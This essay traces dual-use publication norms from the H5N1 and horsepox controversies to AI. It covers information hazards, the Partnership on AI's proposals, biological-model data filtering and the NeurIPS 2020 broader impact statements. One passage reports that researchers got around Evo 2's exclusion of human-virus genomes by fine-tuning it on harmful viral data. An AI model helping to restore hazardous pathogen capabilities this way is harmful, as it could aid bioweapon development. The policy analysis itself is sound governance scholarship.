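In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 bird flu contagious among laboratory mammals. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion through a different experiment and submitted his to *Nature*. The US government had funded the work.

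The NSABB reviewed both manuscripts that autumn. Epstein writes that US officials requested the review, while *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* says the journals' editors did. In December the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish only after removing the details others would need to repeat the experiments. It thought the security risk of full publication outweighed the likely benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of wild birds. Nobody had previously withheld the results of publicly funded research at this stage because of the risk of misuse.

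*Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* records the board chair's explanation that people with a legitimate need should still get the details. The advice therefore depended on a second channel, in which somebody would keep the full text, decide who qualified to read it and send it across borders.

Scientists who wanted full publication said health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds. Their opponents feared that publishing the genetic sequences would make it much easier for a malicious person to create a dangerous strain, and some thought nobody should have done the experiments. In January 2012 the lead researchers and their colleagues, 39 people in all, agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

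After a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. A few days later the US government asked the NSABB to look at revised manuscripts, which gave more information about how easily the altered viruses spread. In March the board reversed its advice, voting unanimously to recommend full publication of one paper and 12 to 6 for the other. *Nature* published its paper in May and *Science* published the other a month later, according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*.

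*One Study, Two Paths*, an account from 2012, gives two reasons for the reversal. The board had come to think the research less dangerous than it first seemed. But Ken Berns, one of its members, said the truth was that "they couldn't make redaction work". There was no good international mechanism for sending the details to the people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job.

If the new information persuaded the board, the review worked as it should, though the split vote suggests that the revised manuscripts did not reassure everyone. If Berns was right, some members dropped a precaution because nobody had built the means to carry it out. Neither the US government nor the World Health Organization set up an office to vet readers and pass on the H5N1 details. AI researchers had more to learn from Berns's explanation, because sharing a result only with trusted people was also one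 of their favourite proposals. OpenAI and the Grover team both tried it in 2019.

### US oversight moves to the funding stage

The dispute showed that the United States had no general policy on research that could create a pandemic virus. The policies that followed focused on funding.

The first policy appeared in March 2012, shortly after the NSABB's reversal. It required federal agencies to scrutinize any proposal that involved one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and could reasonably lead to one of seven effects, such as easier transmission. An agency could refuse to fund good science if it saw no way to reduce the risk enough. Epstein notes that the policy would have subjected the H5N1 experiments to this scrutiny when the researchers first proposed them.

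The Department of Health and Human Services added stricter rules for H5N1 research in 2013. It would fund work to make the virus more transmissible only if such a virus could also arise naturally, no safer method could answer the same question, and the researchers expected to share their findings broadly. By 2017 the White House's guidance asked instead for results to be "responsibly communicated", which leaves room for withholding some findings.

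A more important change concerned what triggers a review. A list of organisms is easy to apply, but it misses anything nobody thought to include. In 2016 the NSABB proposed extra review for any experiment that scientists could reasonably anticipate would produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans, whatever organism they started with. Some researchers objected that they couldn't know the properties of a virus before making it. Epstein replies that it is too late to prevent an experiment's risks once the experiment is over.

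In about seven years, the department evaluated only four proposals under the framework that adopted this test. It approved two after changes, funded only the less risky part of another, and rejected the last. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might generate such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of this research escaped review, and Epstein finds neither explanation very reassuring.

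Epstein traces a series of policies that runs to May 2024. All of them apply only to government-funded research, and extending them to private research would take new regulations or a new law.

### Horsepox

The gap for private research had mattered in January 2018, when *PLOS ONE* published a paper by David Evans of the University of Alberta and his colleagues, who had built the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox does not infect people, and nobody had found it in the wild since the 1980s. But its relative, smallpox, killed hundreds of millions of people before vaccination eradicated it in 1980, and few people are now immune. Critics said the paper made it technically easier to make smallpox from scratch.

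Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a New York company, had paid for the work as a possible step toward a new smallpox vaccine (Imperiale, 2018, *Re-creation of Horsepox Virus*). The study fell outside the US rules. Evans said advisers in the Canadian government had approved it.

This left the decision to the journals. Several people wrote letters asking journals not to publish the paper, according to MIT Media Lab's *A controversial virus study reveals a critical flaw*. ScienceAlert reported that two journals rejected it before *PLOS ONE* accepted it. A committee at *PLOS ONE* had considered the dangers and unanimously favoured publication, according to WORLD's *Home grown smallpox*. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University who had raised the risks beforehand, argued in Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018)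 that the committee had not rigorously answered the questions the US government recommends asking about such research. He called on the committee to publish any further evidence it had.

Evans defended the paper by saying that it contained nothing new to specialists. He told CIDRAP that the many other scientists who could have done the same "don't need blueprints" (*Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*). DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018) gave him some support in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis of Horsepox Virus*. They thought the publication might help only experienced people, since much of the information was already in print. Koblentz replied that the promised benefits were illusory because safe smallpox vaccines already existed. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, agreed that the benefits did not justify the risks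 and asked for stronger oversight of all research that makes a pandemic more likely.

Evans defended the paper by arguing that it added only a little to the existing literature, an argument that Shevlane and Dafoe would later tell AI researchers to disregard. If every author in a field reasons this way, the literature becomes a manual even though no single paper was dangerous. The argument still has some merit, because DiEuliis and Gronvall were asking who would gain from the paper, and if only experts would, there are fewer people to worry about.

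The horsepox case also shows a weakness in any system that relies on journals. Each journal decides alone, and a paper needs only one acceptance. The first two journals' refusals, whatever the reasons for them, did not protect the public once a third accepted the paper. With H5N1, one board had reviewed both papers and one government had financial leverage over the research. Evans's team had private money, worked in another country and could choose where to submit. AI companies are in much the same position, and they can also publish without a journal.

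### Information hazards in biotechnology

In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), Lewis, Millett and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security drew wider lessons from such cases. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information may cause harm or help someone cause it.

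Lewis and colleagues argued that biologists' security rules, designed for physical materials, work poorly for information. A published genetic sequence can't be locked up in a laboratory the way a virus can. They also found no "bright lines" between safe and dangerous knowledge. Much of it can be used for good or harm, and most of it adds a little to what is already public. The danger also depends on the reader, since a technique might be useful to a hostile government with its own laboratories but useless to a lone terrorist.

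They warned that secrecy can backfire, particularly when it comes late. A public fight over whether to publish a paper advertises it and tells bad actors which approaches experts find most frightening. In the case of H5N1, for example, Fouchier announced his result at a conference and described the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", so the press had covered the story before the NSABB gave its advice. Warnings can also backfire. Lewis and colleagues cite evidence that American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to begin a biological weapons programme.

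Another of their cases shows a drawback of caution. In 2013 a team reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralize. The team got permission to publish without the genetic sequence because no treatment existed. Withholding the sequence also kept most other laboratories from working on a treatment or checking the claim. When other laboratories later received samples of the bacterium, their tests contradicted the original findings about the sequence and the antitoxins, and showed that the danger was smaller than reported.

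Lewis and colleagues drew three pieces of advice from these cases. Scientists should try to predict hazards before they do the work, when they can still change the plan. They should ask how much the information would help good and bad actors, compared with what is already available. And they should disclose it in whatever way puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage.

They add some rules of thumb. If a weapon requires several pieces of knowledge, the piece hardest to discover is the most dangerous to publish. Information is more hazardous when it can replace something the attacker lacks, such as money or skill. A hazard may grow as a related technique gets cheaper. When scientists don't know how dangerous a result is, they should usually lean toward caution, because underestimating the danger does more harm than overestimating it.

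That last rule fits poorly with the botulinum case, where caution delayed the tests that would have settled the question. Lewis and colleagues partly address this by placing a high value on any information that clarifies a hazard. But someone still has to decide which outsiders may do the checking, which remained undecided after the H5N1 episode.

Much of this applies directly to AI. Trained weights, for example, are information that replaces the money needed to train a model. Predicting hazards early also helps in practice, because a team that changes its plan to avoid them has nothing to withhold from reviewers later.

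### What the Partnership on AI wanted to borrow

Staff at the Partnership on AI (PAI) studied these precedents during its project on publication norms. The project page, *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, mentions both H5N1 and horsepox, and cites the horsepox case as a sign that biologists had not settled how to publish responsibly either. In December 2020 the staff published an essay on H5N1, *What the AI Community Can Learn From Sneezing Ferrets*.

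The Partnership on AI's white paper of May 2021, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, cites the essay for an encouraging point and a cautionary one. Biosecurity researchers widely accept some responsibility for the effects of their work, and they have norms and institutions to support it. But because the NSABB reversed its advice, nobody found out whether the journals would have followed the original recommendation.

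In its suggestions for further work, separate from its six formal recommendations, the white paper encouraged the field to explore whether AI needed a body similar to the NSABB. The US government had created that board after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, and PAI hoped the AI field would not wait for a comparable shock. PAI saw two main limits to the model. The NSABB is an American body, so AI would need counterparts in other countries, and the H5N1 case had left the board's effectiveness unclear.

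PAI had also suggested a looser arrangement on its project page, in which it could coordinate a pool of security experts, social scientists, representatives of affected communities and even science fiction writers to advise on difficult publication decisions. Strict confidentiality agreements would reassure companies that their work would not reach competitors. This would have suited AI better in one respect, because a team could ask for advice before posting anything online. But a team confident that its work was harmless would have had no reason to ask, and *PLOS ONE*'s committee shows that critics can worry most about people who are confident.

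The other proposal was to sort AI research into risk levels, similar to biosafety levels. The white paper lists six factors that might put research at a higher level:

- It makes certain activities vastly more scalable.
- It affects vulnerable communities or involves protected characteristics.
- It is a significant advance in a contentious domain.
- It departs radically from common machine learning designs.
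- It makes it possible to impersonate humans or human capabilities.
- Its applications could infringe human rights or civil liberties, or degrade institutions.

PAI called the list incomplete and said such research needed more scrutiny but was not inherently problematic. It thought clear levels would help funders choose projects, publishers decide which papers needed extra review or cuts, and researchers understand what was expected of them. Journals in stem cell research had set a precedent by basing their ethical guidelines on the work of an international scientific society.

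The list is far from a working scale. A biosafety level is assigned to an organism and comes with procedures for handling it. PAI's factors have no thresholds, and the white paper does not specify how many a paper must meet to reach a given level, or what researchers would then have to do. The factor about human capabilities could cover much of AI, which often aims to imitate what people do. GPT-2 would easily have met that factor and arguably the one about scale, but so would a harmless translation program.

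PAI's factors also combine different kinds of concern, whereas biosafety levels rank organisms by one kind of danger. The list includes discrimination, surveillance and technical novelty, and two careful reviewers could disagree about which matters most. PAI acknowledged that judgements of risk are subjective and saw levels as a way to make them more robust. The American experience with pandemic viruses suggests that making such judgements robust is hard even in a field with a narrower concern. The test there had only two conditions, yet biosafety professionals seem to have read it very differently from the officials who applied it.

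PAI adopted the idea of information hazards. It worried that a published discussion of possible misuse could become a "roadmap" for malicious people, and suggested that conferences could require the discussion for review but cut parts of it before publication.

### How far the comparison holds

The main argument for learning from biology is that harm in both fields can be hard to defend against or undo. Biologists also had practical experience with questions that AI researchers were only starting to ask, such as whether rules should cover a list of dangerous things or a set of dangerous results.

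The case against using the biology rules as a model for AI rests partly on differences between institutions. The survey of biosafety professionals suggests that tens of American institutions did work that might create pandemic pathogens, and the government paid for much of it. NeurIPS alone received thousands of papers a year, many from companies that needed no public grant. Someone who downloads a trained model can run it that afternoon, but a reader of a paper about a virus still needs materials, equipment and skills that are hard to learn from reading. Biologists could also start from an official list of 15 agents and toxins, while AI researchers had no agreed list of dangerous models or methods.

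The stakes also differ, because a bird flu release could cause a pandemic, while most machine learning papers carry no comparable risk. People will accept long delays to avoid a pandemic. PAI itself thought that publishing as widely as possible was the responsible course for most research, and that cuts or restricted access should be rare.

But biology's advantages were already shrinking. Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, reported an estimate that only 1% of countries had appropriate oversight of dual-use research with especially dangerous pathogens. They also thought preprints were weakening journal review. In one analysis, 68% of preprint servers did some screening before posting papers. Large biology servers did check for dangerous material, but medRxiv, which had earlier turned away work on pathogens with pandemic potential, began accepting studies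 of the COVID-19 virus so that the findings would spread quickly. Smith and Sandbrink concluded that oversight had to start earlier, for instance when scientists register a study in advance. An AI advisory board that waited for conference submissions would also have acted too late for many papers.

Together, the institutional objections to copying biology's rules are strong for AI as a whole but much weaker for AI models trained on biological data. For those models, the class of dangerous agents already exists, laboratories produce much of the useful data, and public funders often pay for it.

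### What developers and researchers had adopted by 2026

Borrowing between biology and AI went in both directions. Smith and Sandbrink suggested that biologists could offer some risky data and software through an API instead of handing out copies. They cited as a precedent OpenAI's release of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, to a limited group while the company assessed the risks. They warned that such controls might obstruct honest research without stopping misuse, and that judging applicants by their institution's record could shut out scientists in poorer countries.

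According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), developers of biological AI have restricted access to models, screened requests and outputs, and tried to make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. Some also try to lock a model's weights so that further training cannot easily restore what they removed.

The most distinctive safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model that learns patterns in DNA much as GPT-2 learned patterns in text, excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. The model did worse on tasks involving those viruses, so the exclusion had some effect. But other researchers later got around the exclusion by fine-tuning Evo 2 (training the finished model a little further) on data from 110 harmful human viruses.

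This result shows that withholding data while releasing weights works only against people who can't obtain the missing data or don't know how to use it. That may still help, since many potential misusers lack those skills, but it will not stop a capable team while the genomes are public.

How much to exclude is also uncertain. Leaving out only a few viruses preserves more useful knowledge, but a model may be able to infer something about the excluded viruses from their relatives. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies this problem by training models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on proteins from which progressively larger groups of viruses have been removed. The smallest exclusion removes viruses that infect humans, and the largest removes all viruses and similar non-viral proteins. Each model is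 then tested on viral proteins it has not seen.

Other scientists want to control the data at its source. At a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data to keep AI from helping anyone develop biological weapons. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), also presented at NeurIPS, proposes five "Biosecurity Data Levels" for information about pathogens. The name recalls biosafety levels, but these levels classify data, which is closer to what PAI had in mind in 2021. The paper recommends tools to track sensitive data and secure computing environments where approved researchers can work with it. It favours controlling data because AI is getting easier to obtain, while good biological data remains expensive and takes expertise to produce.

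A related article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), asks governments and research funders to restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data and to review the restrictions regularly. The main worry is data that links a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, a co-author, told Axios that the concern was not the standard versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Iraola Iribarren (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had called for such safeguards in an open letter. If adopted, these proposals would restore something like the leverage that funders had over H5N1 research, but they couldn't recall data that is already public.

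Biology's vocabulary also appears in ordinary AI papers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models can help people with little training in biology perform at or above expert level on certain computer-based tasks. Its impact statement acknowledges that this finding is itself an attention hazard, because it advertises what the models can do. The paper cites the NSABB in defence of publishing, and says that it leaves out operational detail and gives only aggregated results. The NSABB initially recommended a similar redaction for H5N1, but here the authors chose it themselves.

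No public AI counterpart to the NSABB seems to have emerged by December 2026. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography that year, they consulted the US government directly. Developers of biological models still largely decide for themselves which data to leave out. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* calls for a shared deliberative process to replace those separate decisions.

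## 2020: NeurIPS requires a statement of broader impact

The organizers of NeurIPS required everyone who submitted a paper to the 2020 conference to write about the paper's possible effects on society, good and bad. A dozen computer scientists had proposed the idea two years earlier. The requirement needed no advisory board or risk levels, and the organizers had already tried it when the Partnership on AI published its essay on bird flu in December 2020.

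### A proposal to change peer review

Brent Hecht of Northwestern University and eleven colleagues belonged to the Future of Computing Academy, part of the ACM, a large professional society for computer scientists. They posted their proposal online in March 2018 and later archived it as *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021). Nine of the twelve listed only a university affiliation, one listed only Amazon, and two listed both a company and a university.

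Hecht and colleagues complained that computer scientists told readers, funders and reporters about the benefits of their work but not the harm. Researchers who automated a task, for example, praised the time it saved without mentioning the people who had done it for a living. The group compared this to doctors writing about a treatment's benefits and ignoring its side effects. Axios' *Confronting demons of the computer age* (2018) reported a speech that July in which Hecht said computer scientists could tell their grandchildren they had just been doing their jobs, probably like people in the oil and tobacco industries, or that they had taken responsibility.

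They proposed that peer reviewers require every paper and grant proposal to consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Authors might do this in a section near the end, citing research or reputable journalism for each claim. Under the proposal's rough test of what was reasonable, authors should address any relevant harm that had received significant press coverage. Reviewers would be lenient at first, and each subfield could write stricter guidelines later.

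One of their examples was a device that lets a disabled person do alone what once required a paid helper. Its inventor would have to mention the helper's lost job and the companionship the user might miss, and could then suggest ways to replace that companionship.

If research would still do more harm than good, Hecht and colleagues wanted its authors to describe technologies or laws that could reduce the harm. If that was not enough, they thought reviewers of grant proposals should be very critical, because taxpayers should not have to fund research that hurts them. They argued that conferences should still publish such papers, but that a researcher who kept choosing harmful projects should find it as hard to get a job or promotion as a plagiarist does. This was a drastic suggestion for a proposal they presented as a small change to peer review. They also asked technology journalists to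 question companies about the downsides of their products, since many of those products never go through peer review.

Hecht and colleagues expected authors to object that nobody can predict every use of a technology. They replied that researchers already make predictions whenever they claim their work will help society, and that many harms are easy to foresee. The threat that self-driving vehicles posed to jobs, for instance, had been obvious for years. This is a good answer to authors who claim benefits, but it is weaker against a mathematician who claims none. Authors could also respond by deleting their speculation about benefits instead of adding a discussion of harms.

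They also predicted that some authors would reuse a stock paragraph from paper to paper. They discouraged this, but thought even a stock paragraph was better than no statement.

### What the 2020 rule required

NeurIPS's four program chairs, Hsuan-Tien Lin, Maria-Florina Balcan, Raia Hadsell and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, adopted the central idea. Their *Call For Papers* (2020) required authors to include "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work", covering its ethical aspects and future consequences for society, and to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. A separate new rule required authors to disclose their funding and competing interests if their papers were accepted.

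Papers were due on 5 June 2020. A submission could have eight pages of content. The broader impact statement went before the references and did not count toward this limit, so authors could finish a paper and then add the statement without changing the rest.

The section was compulsory, but authors could leave it almost empty. In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) allowed anyone whose work was very theoretical, or too general to suggest a particular application, to write that a discussion was "not applicable". According to Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, the conference's paper template offered this option more broadly, to any authors who believed that the requirement did not apply to them. The option was used in about 10% of accepted papers and 25% of accepted theory papers.

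The chairs gave everyone else template sentences, with blanks for the positive effects, the negative effects and the results of a system failure. These templates seem likely to lead to the stock paragraphs that Hecht and colleagues had warned about.

The chairs also recommended reading the 2018 proposal, a blog post by Hecht, an example from a published paper, and *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement*, from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. Ashurst, Anderljung and their five co-authors, including Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, called the guide's advice unofficial. They hoped that practice in assessing impact would gradually improve machine learning researchers' understanding of how to govern technology.

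The organizers changed their minds about whether reviewers should see the statements. In February 2020 Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, said that statements would appear only in the final versions of papers, to avoid compromising anonymous review, according to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020). In later answers, the chairs told authors to include the statement in the submission.

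For 2020, NeurIPS added a question to its review form on whether the authors had adequately addressed their work's broader impact. Reviewers could answer yes, no or only partially. Another new question was whether the submission raised ethical concerns. The form's examples were work that introduces or worsens unfair bias and work meant mainly to hurt people. Reviewers had to keep any such concern out of their overall score.

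The chairs told authors that a paper could not be rejected solely for an inadequate statement. Hecht's blog post gave reviewers similar advice. *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment* (Hullman, 2020) quotes him as telling them to judge how rigorously authors disclosed their work's effects, not the effects themselves.

The chairs kept Hecht and colleagues' ideas of a separate section, a demand for both good and bad effects, and a lenient start, but dropped much of the rigour. The call for papers did not require references for each claimed effect or ideas for reducing harms, and it gave no test of which harms authors had to address. It also left out the proposal to count harmful projects against researchers in their careers. But the chairs were stricter about publication. Hecht and colleagues wanted conferences to publish even harmful research, while the chairs reserved the right to reject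 a paper for ethical considerations "regardless of scientific quality or contribution".

### The ethics review

To exercise that right, the program chairs appointed an ethics advisor and invited 22 ethics reviewers with expertise in fields such as AI policy and fairness.

Ethics reviewers assessed a paper only if an ordinary reviewer had flagged it and briefly explained the concern, and the area chair agreed that there was a problem. The paper also needed strong technical reviews, so that nobody debated the ethics of a paper that the conference would reject anyway. The original reviewers, the area chair and the senior area chair all took part in the assessment before the chairs rejected a paper on ethical grounds.

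Thirteen papers reached the ethics reviewers, according to the program chairs' report, which Hullman quotes at length. The chairs rejected four and accepted seven on conditions. The quoted passage does not mention the other two, which the chairs presumably accepted as they were. Some of the seven needed a thorough revision of the broader impact section, with a clearer discussion of risks and how to reduce them, although a poor statement could not get papers that had not been flagged rejected. Others needed changes to the research itself, such as the removal of a problematic dataset. The area chair would check the final version of each of the seven before its acceptance became definite.

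NeurIPS received over 9,400 full papers that year, so the ethics reviewers saw about one in 720. That figure understates how often technical reviewers had ethical concerns, because papers with weak technical reviews were not sent to the ethics reviewers.

The chairs enforced the requirement lightly. About 9% of submissions had no such section, which would be roughly 850 papers, and the chairs rejected none of them for it. They did require the section in the final version of every accepted paper. Most submissions had a section of about 100 words.

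The chairs considered the ethics review a success and praised the quality of the assessments. But Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote in *The Ethics Board* (2021) that he could not tell what criteria had led to the four rejections. He thought they could be legitimate if the authors had violated professional ethics or relied on biased data, but he saw only a fine line between rejecting a paper for such reasons and rejecting it because reviewers disliked its results or its questions.

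### Could a paper fail on ethics alone?

A later study makes the record on this point less clear. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) write in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021.

The study is mistaken, because the 2020 call for papers explicitly allowed rejections on ethical grounds. Littman had also told VentureBeat in February that a flagged paper would need a positive assessment from the ethics reviewers as well as the technical ones. The program chairs reported that they had rejected four papers "because of ethical considerations", and all four had strong technical reviews. Jessica Hullman, who co-wrote the study, had quoted both the call for papers and the chairs' report in December 2020.

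The mistake probably comes from the chairs' promise not to reject a paper solely because of its broader impact section. That promise applied only to the statement and did not cover the research itself. *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues, 2020), the abstract for a workshop at the conference, describes the statement and the ethical criteria for reviewers as two separate mechanisms.

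The statement could still affect a paper's ethics review, which Hullman saw as a problem. Suppose an author knows of a danger that reviewers would probably miss. If the author describes it honestly, a reviewer may flag the paper, and the ethics reviewers may then recommend against it. The statement would not itself be the reason for a rejection, but nobody would have raised the danger without it. Hullman thought it would be slightly safer for the author not to mention the danger.

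The conditional acceptances are partial evidence against her argument, since some were imposed on authors who had discussed the risks too little. But only flagged papers faced that penalty, so an author whose paper raised no concerns had nothing to gain from candour.

Hullman also found the purpose of the statements unclear. The organizers mostly seemed to value reflection for its own sake, as practice for researchers. But she heard arguments in talks and panel discussions that suggested a second aim, to give other people the information to decide which technologies researchers should pursue. Only the second aim depends on honest disclosure, which the rules did little to reward.

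### First reactions

Researchers began arguing about the requirement as soon as it appeared. Roger Grosse, of the Vector Institute in Toronto, said it would "lead to trivialization of important issues", according to VentureBeat. He wanted to leave social impact to researchers who specialize in it, and suggested requiring the conference's corporate sponsors to publish statements about their own impact.

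Joe Redmon disagreed with him. Redmon had created YOLO, a real-time object detection system, then given up computer vision research because he feared what people might do with it. He said that almost no facial recognition research would get published if the field took its broader impact seriously. Deborah Raji, of New York University's AI Now Institute, called the rule a step in the right direction. She argued that companies turn AI research into products so quickly that authors need to think about its uses themselves, and that researchers who leave this to specialists misunderstand their responsibility.

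Raji also said that her education had given her little vocabulary for such questions, and that this was probably why people were "freaking out a little bit". This gives Grosse some support, because people without the vocabulary are likely to write something trivial. Jack Poulson, founder of the watchdog Tech Inquiry, saw a lot of value "even in getting people to think about these things", he told *Nature* in a story that the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted.

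### Three older arrangements

Grosse and Raji disagreed partly about whether such requirements work, and scientists in other fields had some experience with them. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) compares the NeurIPS rule with three older arrangements. Its six authors all worked at Oxford, and five had helped write the guide that the program chairs recommended, so they were sympathetic critics.

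The table follows their comparison. They use "narrow" for effects that result from the research process itself. "Broad" effects also include the downstream consequences of others applying the research.

| Arrangement | Research covered | Effects considered | Good or bad effects | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS statement, 2020 | All except very theoretical work | Broad | Both | After the research |
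| Institutional review boards | Studies of people | Narrow | Both | Before the research |
| Some ACM conferences | Varies | Narrow | Both | After the research |
| Grant applications | All | Broad | Mainly good | Before the research |

Researchers give an institutional review board a description of their project, an assessment of the risks to participants and a plan to reduce them, and usually need its approval to go ahead. These boards were historically rare in computer science but are becoming more common as AI researchers work with psychologists and neuroscientists and collect more data about people. Surveys suggest that people generally consider the boards useful and necessary, but critics complain of bureaucracy, and studies have found that the boards' decisions vary widely. Ordinary peer reviewers are unlikely to agree on the future of society when trained committees disagree this much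 about a fairly well-defined question.

Several ACM conferences on networking and computer performance require a review board's approval for research on users or their data, and also make their own ethical assessment. They seldom reject papers on ethical grounds. In 2015 the committee of one of them, SIGCOMM, considered a study of internet censorship that had used the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without asking for their consent, to check which websites they could reach. After a long debate, the committee published the paper with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy. Prunkl and colleagues concluded that committees have trouble enforcing a norm before their field has agreed on one, and NeurIPS faced much the same problem in 2020.

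The requirements closest in subject to the NeurIPS statement are those for grant applications. The US National Science Foundation judges proposals on two criteria, "intellectual merit" and "broader impacts", and several European funders have had comparable requirements. Some scientists welcome reflecting on their work's effects, while others find it confusing or burdensome and point to the low quality of many statements. The funders' wording tends to emphasize public benefit, so applicants have little reason to mention harm. Hecht and colleagues had wanted grant reviewers to insist that applicants mention it.

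### The nanoscience trial

In a trial that Owen and Goldberg described in 2010, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British funder, required nanoscience researchers applying for a grant to submit a list of risks. It asked for any potential effects on health, society or the environment, and for any ethical concerns.

Most applicants listed fairly minor risks, such as laboratory accidents. Very few discussed effects on the environment, and none discussed future effects on society. In interviews, they said they had lacked guidance on how to assess these effects and felt "out of their depth". The applicants who engaged more fully with the larger risks had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

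Prunkl and colleagues took this mainly as evidence that researchers need guidance and outside help. That fits the interviews, but the applicants were also competing for money, and a long list of serious dangers would not have made their projects look more attractive. It is easier to admit ignorance to an interviewer than to admit playing down risks to win funding. If incentives were part of the problem, better guidance would have helped less than Prunkl and colleagues hoped. NeurIPS authors also had an incentive to play down risks, though a weaker one, because the chairs had promised not to reject papers over the statement.

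The trial had one advantage over the NeurIPS rule because the nanoscientists were still planning their projects and could change them, while NeurIPS authors had finished theirs.

### Predicted benefits and failures

Prunkl and colleagues thought the requirement could still do some good. Machine learning researchers know the technical limits of their own methods better than anyone, so they may notice risks that a lawyer or a sociologist would miss. They may also notice risks years earlier, giving governments more time to respond. Other researchers could then work on a remedy or choose a different project. Even disagreement between statements would be useful, because it would show where the field needed to discuss a risk further. Over time, writing the statements might lead a generation of researchers to consider society when choosing projects.

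Their list of possible failures was at least as long. Statements might be vague, biased or speculative. Like Grosse, they feared the exercise would trivialize ethics, because authors and readers might believe that anyone could work out a discovery's social consequences in a few paragraphs. They pointed out that nobody would ask an ethicist to add a paragraph on whether an algorithm is computationally feasible. Readers who saw only mild risks in a statement might also feel safer than they should. Researchers who resented the work could turn against responsible research in general, and the field might split along political lines.

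Many of these problems have the same causes. Foreseeing how people will use a general technique is hard even for specialists, and computer scientists have no training in it. The organizers had not explained exactly what the statements were for or how reviewers would use them. Working on the statement before the deadline also took time from the research that decided whether the paper was accepted. Hullman (2024), in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, later asked why anyone expected a few sentences, perhaps added at the last minute, to address such a question adequately. Prunkl and colleagues also expected employers to pressure researchers to emphasize benefits, particularly at companies that sell products or fear lawsuits.

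Prunkl and colleagues suggested that conferences explain the purpose of the requirement, publish example statements, give researchers access to ethics experts and award prizes for good statements. They also encouraged authors to cite each other's statements, since researchers want citations. Making reviewers assess the statements properly would give authors a stronger reason to take them seriously, but it would add work to an already strained review process. Prunkl and colleagues wanted conferences to keep the requirement only if its benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

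None of these suggestions would change the timing. In 2021 the chairs of the language-technology conference NAACL ran their own ethics review, rejecting one paper and accepting six that had met conditions. They found the process highly valuable but very difficult to do well, and concluded in *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) that as much of it as possible should happen before submission. By the time authors submit a paper, they have already collected the data and trained the model, and they may have posted a preprint.

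## What authors wrote in the 2020 statements and thought of the exercise

The statements in the papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020 were public, so researchers could check them against the failures that Prunkl and colleagues had predicted. The researchers who did so were mostly sympathetic to the idea of such statements. Carolyn Ashurst, who led the largest study, had co-written the guide that the program chairs recommended to authors.

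### How authors approached the task

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020), by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault of the Montreal company Element AI, describes an anonymous online survey. The project began as an internal discussion at the company. Abuhamad and Rheault advertised the survey through researchers' Slack channels, email lists and social media, and 50 people answered. About 72% were academics and 23.5% worked in industry, and graduate students were the largest group by career stage. Only 37 of the 50 respondents (74%) had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year.

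Abuhamad and Rheault's sample of 37 authors was small and self-selected. Even in a random sample of that size, a result of 75% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. People with strong feelings about the requirement were probably more likely to fill in the questionnaire.

The great majority of the 37 respondents spent less than two hours on their statement. Just under half spent less than one hour, according to Ashurst and colleagues, who drew on the same survey. Almost half said the task was not challenging. Thirty-one wrote the statement with their co-authors, without outside help.

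More than 75% of submitters believed the statements were not considered at all, and almost 90% thought it unclear how reviewers would judge whether a statement was adequate. Yet 43% were confident or very confident that their own statement met the requirement. These answers are consistent if authors expected no consequences. The chairs had promised not to reject papers over the statement, so authors who thought it hardly mattered were fairly accurate about the rules.

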